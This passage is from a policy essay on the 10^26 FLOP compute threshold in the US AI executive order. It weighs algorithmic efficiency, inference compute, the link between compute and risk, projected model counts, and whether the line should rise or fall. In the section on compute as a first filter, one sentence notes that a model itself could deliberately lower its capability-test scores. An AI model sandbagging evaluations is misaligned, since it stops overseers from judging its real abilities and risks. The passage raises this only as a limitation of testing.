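Parameter count differs from compute because a small model can train on more data, but the example still holds. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) put Falcon 180B's training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. If Llama 3 8B trained on about as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, it used roughly 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth as much as Falcon 180B.

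The threshold can work even if some small models beat larger ones, as long as the most capable models of the day are among those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this has consistently been true of frontier language models.

That argument was good when GPT-4 was both the leading model and the largest known one, but it has become much weaker since. GPT-4.5 scored about the same as a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained with less than a hundredth of the compute. Grok 4 is still the largest known training run, but Transformer reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

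The most direct evidence came on 4 December 2026 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. A few took far less. He also said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

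It isn't clear whether the models he meant include Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index that autumn. GPT-4.5, whose training compute was 3.8 times the threshold, scores 137.6. If even one of the leading models of 2026 was trained with less than 10^26 operations, the threshold excluded a model of the kind that officials had wanted to hear about.

### DeepSeek and computation at the time of use

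DeepSeek's models show how much a developer can achieve at a small fraction of the threshold. The company made R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3 to reason through problems, with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute again:

3.3 × 10^24 + 0.2 × (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 4% of the general threshold. According to an essay Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of this training.

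The same essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 50% on the hardest level of a mathematics test, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, o1's total would then be at most about 4.2 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

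Some of o1's gain came from computation at the time of use. A reasoning model uses compute for each token it writes before it answers, and a count of training operations leaves this out. Users can also extend what a model can do with even less compute, by giving it a search engine, a coding tool or the text of several books along with the question. None of these adds to the training count either.

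*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that would take both kinds of compute into account, a weighted sum of their logarithms:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at the time of use)

If training compute and compute per answer had equal weight, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference by using ten times as much on each answer. After a model is released, users decide how much compute to use on each answer, so a developer could not report that amount to regulators before training, when the order called for a report.

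Heim and Koessler knew about this problem but expected it to stay small. They cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety buffer. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling, and recommended leaving post-training compute out of the count because it was usually around 1% of pre-training compute.

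The second part of that advice has held up poorly. The figure for R1-Zero was 20%, and in 2025 Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. The advice about a buffer has held up better. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4o and o1, but not DeepSeek's models.

### Capability and risk

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. Many abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can be used for both good and harm. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more, so failures matter more. But risk also depends on other factors, including how many people want to misuse a model and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

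In their account, compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but all three links are imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, a made-up figure, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody knows the real correlations.

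Hooker points out that two models with the same training compute can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. This is a weak objection to the order, which deliberately covered models with and without safeguards. Training compute determined who had to report, and the government would then have learned from the red-team results how well the safeguards worked.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* objects that bias, disinformation and unreliable answers occur in models far below the thresholds. A small system used in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one in a laboratory. Heim and Koessler agree that those problems need other rules that do not depend on compute. The reporting duties were about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the objection shows that the thresholds were limited in scope, not that they failed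 to serve their purpose.

No published study seems to have measured how well training compute predicts dangerous abilities across a wide range of general models. The best recent evidence is indirect, and it supports the second premise better than the first.

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with public weights. On its own, the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they fixed. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so this is fairly close to the order's own example of automated cyberattack.

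The training compute of GLM 5.3 is unknown. Its developer, Zhipu, used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the earlier GLM-4.7, and the general threshold of 10^26 is 23 times as high. A model below the threshold can therefore probably now do what the order was meant to guard against. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that this will become common, because reasoning at the time of use, compression and better tools are giving advanced abilities to models small enough to run on consumer devices.

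### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They don't claim that it can measure danger, and they would base decisions about safety measures on later tests.

Compute is a practical basis for a reporting threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud company can check it without seeing how the model works. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but they are expensive and require a model to test, and a developer or even the model itself could deliberately lower the scores. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against using compute alone and suggested that it might work best as an inexpensive way to find developers who deserve more scrutiny.

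Some critics of compute thresholds still see a limited use for this one. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, a post for the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani doubted that compute or any other criterion fixed in advance could predict how risky an individual model would be. They pointed out that anyone can cheaply fine-tune an openly released model to behave very differently, without having to report it. But they thought the reports, taken together, could give the government a better picture of the risks. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* opposes thresholds in general but calls this one fine for getting the leading companies to talk to the government.

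The filter argument works for harmless models above the line, since their developers only file some reports and the government loses a little time. But it doesn't address dangerous models below the line, which never reach the second stage. The evidence from GLM 5.3 and from Anthropic is about this second kind of mistake, so it weakens even the modest version of the case.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the capability benchmark in the June 2026 order is a sounder basis for oversight than Biden's approach. The benchmark does seem better for catching dangerous models of any size, but not for giving early warning.

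### Training just below the line

A compute threshold also fails as a filter if developers can avoid it. Narayanan and colleagues expected that, if reporting proved burdensome, developers might build two tiers of models, ignoring the threshold for the top tier and keeping the second just under it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* likewise argued that large companies would have a reason to use less compute to avoid scrutiny.

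There is no public evidence that any developer deliberately kept a model just below the threshold. If many had, the known models should cluster between about 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. None of Epoch AI's published estimates fall in that range. The closest are Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25, and GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25, below it and Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26, above it. This gap is weak evidence against the practice, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three can't show whether a model was at 90% of the threshold or well over it.

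GPT-5 is a poor example of a model kept under the threshold to avoid regulation, because OpenAI released it almost seven months after the order was revoked, when no federal reporting duty remained. Anthropic is a more plausible case, since California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic had been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10^25, which a company trying to avoid the rules would be unlikely to do. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient.

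The cost of reporting also gives developers little reason to train just below the threshold. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 saves about $14 million in chip time, roughly 20 times even a pessimistic estimate of a year's reporting costs. As Narayanan and colleagues noted, a developer that can get the same model with less compute will do so anyway. Otherwise, staying under the threshold would mean accepting a less capable model just to avoid reporting.

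### How near the line stayed to the frontier

When Biden signed the order, the general threshold was 4.8 times GPT-4's estimated compute. Rahman and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that the leading models would pass it that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually, and that thresholds might have to rise to keep up with the most advanced models.

Three years after the order, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at 5.0 times the threshold. When the order was issued, the threshold exceeded the largest known run by about the same factor. The gap has stayed this small because the largest known run has not grown since Grok 4. Secrecy may explain part of that, but McCandlish's statement suggests that some leading developers did hold back on compute.

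*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had anticipated this. It collected reports that the leading companies were struggling to improve their models by scaling up pre-training, partly for lack of good data, and warned of serious consequences for rules that assumed scaling would continue. The slowdown supports the third premise, because a fixed threshold stays close to the largest runs for longer if those runs stop growing. But it also weakens the first premise, since the runs may have stopped growing because developers found other ways to improve their models.

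### How many models are above it

Epoch AI projected in May 2025 how many notable models would exceed various compute thresholds. It estimated the size of the largest run in each future year from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum as it has been since 2010, and counted the models above each threshold. Its median scenario continues past trends. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at about $30 billion for the largest cluster, and in the aggressive one it reaches about $1 trillion by 2030.

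| Start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | About 10 | |
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2028 | | About 80 | |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These are cumulative counts of models above 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects slower growth, with 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, a count that Epoch AI's median projection reaches about a year earlier.

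Only three known models, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, are currently estimated to be above 10^26. That is fewer than a third of the roughly 10 projected for the start of 2026 and, with a month to go, well short of the conservative figure for 2027.

The comparison is not quite fair, because developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer publish enough for anyone to estimate the training compute of most new models. The conservative projection would be right if seven of these undisclosed models were above the threshold, which is easy to believe. The median projection would require 27, which is much harder to believe now that Anthropic has said most of its 2026 models don't exceed the threshold.

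The number of models above a fixed threshold grows over time. Rahman and colleagues counted 21 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2022 and 42 in 2023, and by May 2025 Epoch AI thought at least 324 models had probably passed that level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that this kind of growth could strain regulators and burden more and more developers.

How much this matters depends on what the rule demands. Under BIS's proposal, a company would have sent one notice a quarter, however many models it was training. Fifteen companies, the most BIS thought might be covered, would have sent at most 60 notices a year. Even 235 models would have been manageable if they came from a few dozen companies. A rule that required the government to examine each model before release would have become hard to manage with far fewer models.

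### Raising the line or lowering it

The order required Commerce to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis" but gave no formula for doing so. Heim and Koessler recommended that Commerce check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needed to change. BIS kept the threshold at 10^26 in its only proposal.

How far the line should have moved, and in which direction, depends on what it was for. If Commerce wanted to stay 4.8 times above the largest models, it would have had to match their growth, which Epoch AI put at 4.6-fold a year. After *t* years, the threshold would be:

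10^26 × 4.6^*t*

This means raising the threshold by 46% every quarter, or tenfold every 18 months. To keep covering models with the same capabilities, Commerce would instead have had to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates of this improvement range from 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year.

| Aim | October 2023 | October 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
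| Stay the same distance above the largest models | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 9.7 × 10^27 |
| Cover the same capabilities, slow progress in algorithms | 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Cover the same capabilities, fast progress in algorithms | 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the two aims are at least 570-fold apart. No single number can serve both.

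Raising the threshold exempts models as capable as those it used to cover. Suppose Commerce had updated it continuously on the 4.6-fold trend. When OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 in May 2024, the threshold would have been about 2.3 × 10^26, and the planned run of 3.8 × 10^26 would have exceeded it. By late September, when xAI probably began training Grok 3, the threshold would have been about 4 × 10^26. Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10^26, would have been exempt, though it used almost as much compute as GPT-4.5. By July 2025 the threshold would have been 1.3 × 10^27, far above Grok 4. A threshold that starts above the frontier and rises at the same rate covers only models well above the trend.

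There are still reasons to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that a precautionary threshold should go up once regulators have examined models of a given size and found them safe. That is sensible, but it would justify raising the threshold only after those examinations, not in line with a growth rate. They also note that computing is getting cheaper, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $140 million in 2023 would cost about $52 million three years later, so the threshold would start to cover smaller companies. California's law addresses this more directly through its revenue test.

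Hooker would replace the fixed number with a relative one, much as the European Union defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Regulators would rank each year's models on several measures of risk and examine the top 5 to 10%. On Epoch AI's median projection of 162 notable models in 2030, that would be 8 to 16, so the workload would stay predictable. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would rank in the top tenth, so the government would lose its early warning.

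The case for lowering the threshold has become stronger since 2023. Anthropic's figure of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the order's 10^26. A tenfold cut over the 32 months between the order and June 2026 would match algorithms becoming about 2.4 times more efficient each year, which is towards the lower end of Epoch AI's range. McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

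Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, since society may get better at defending itself against models of a given capability. Lowering it would also bring in many more models. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* found 33 that had probably used at least that much compute, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 by the end of 2028. But Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, so the number of companies reporting would grow much more slowly than the number of models.
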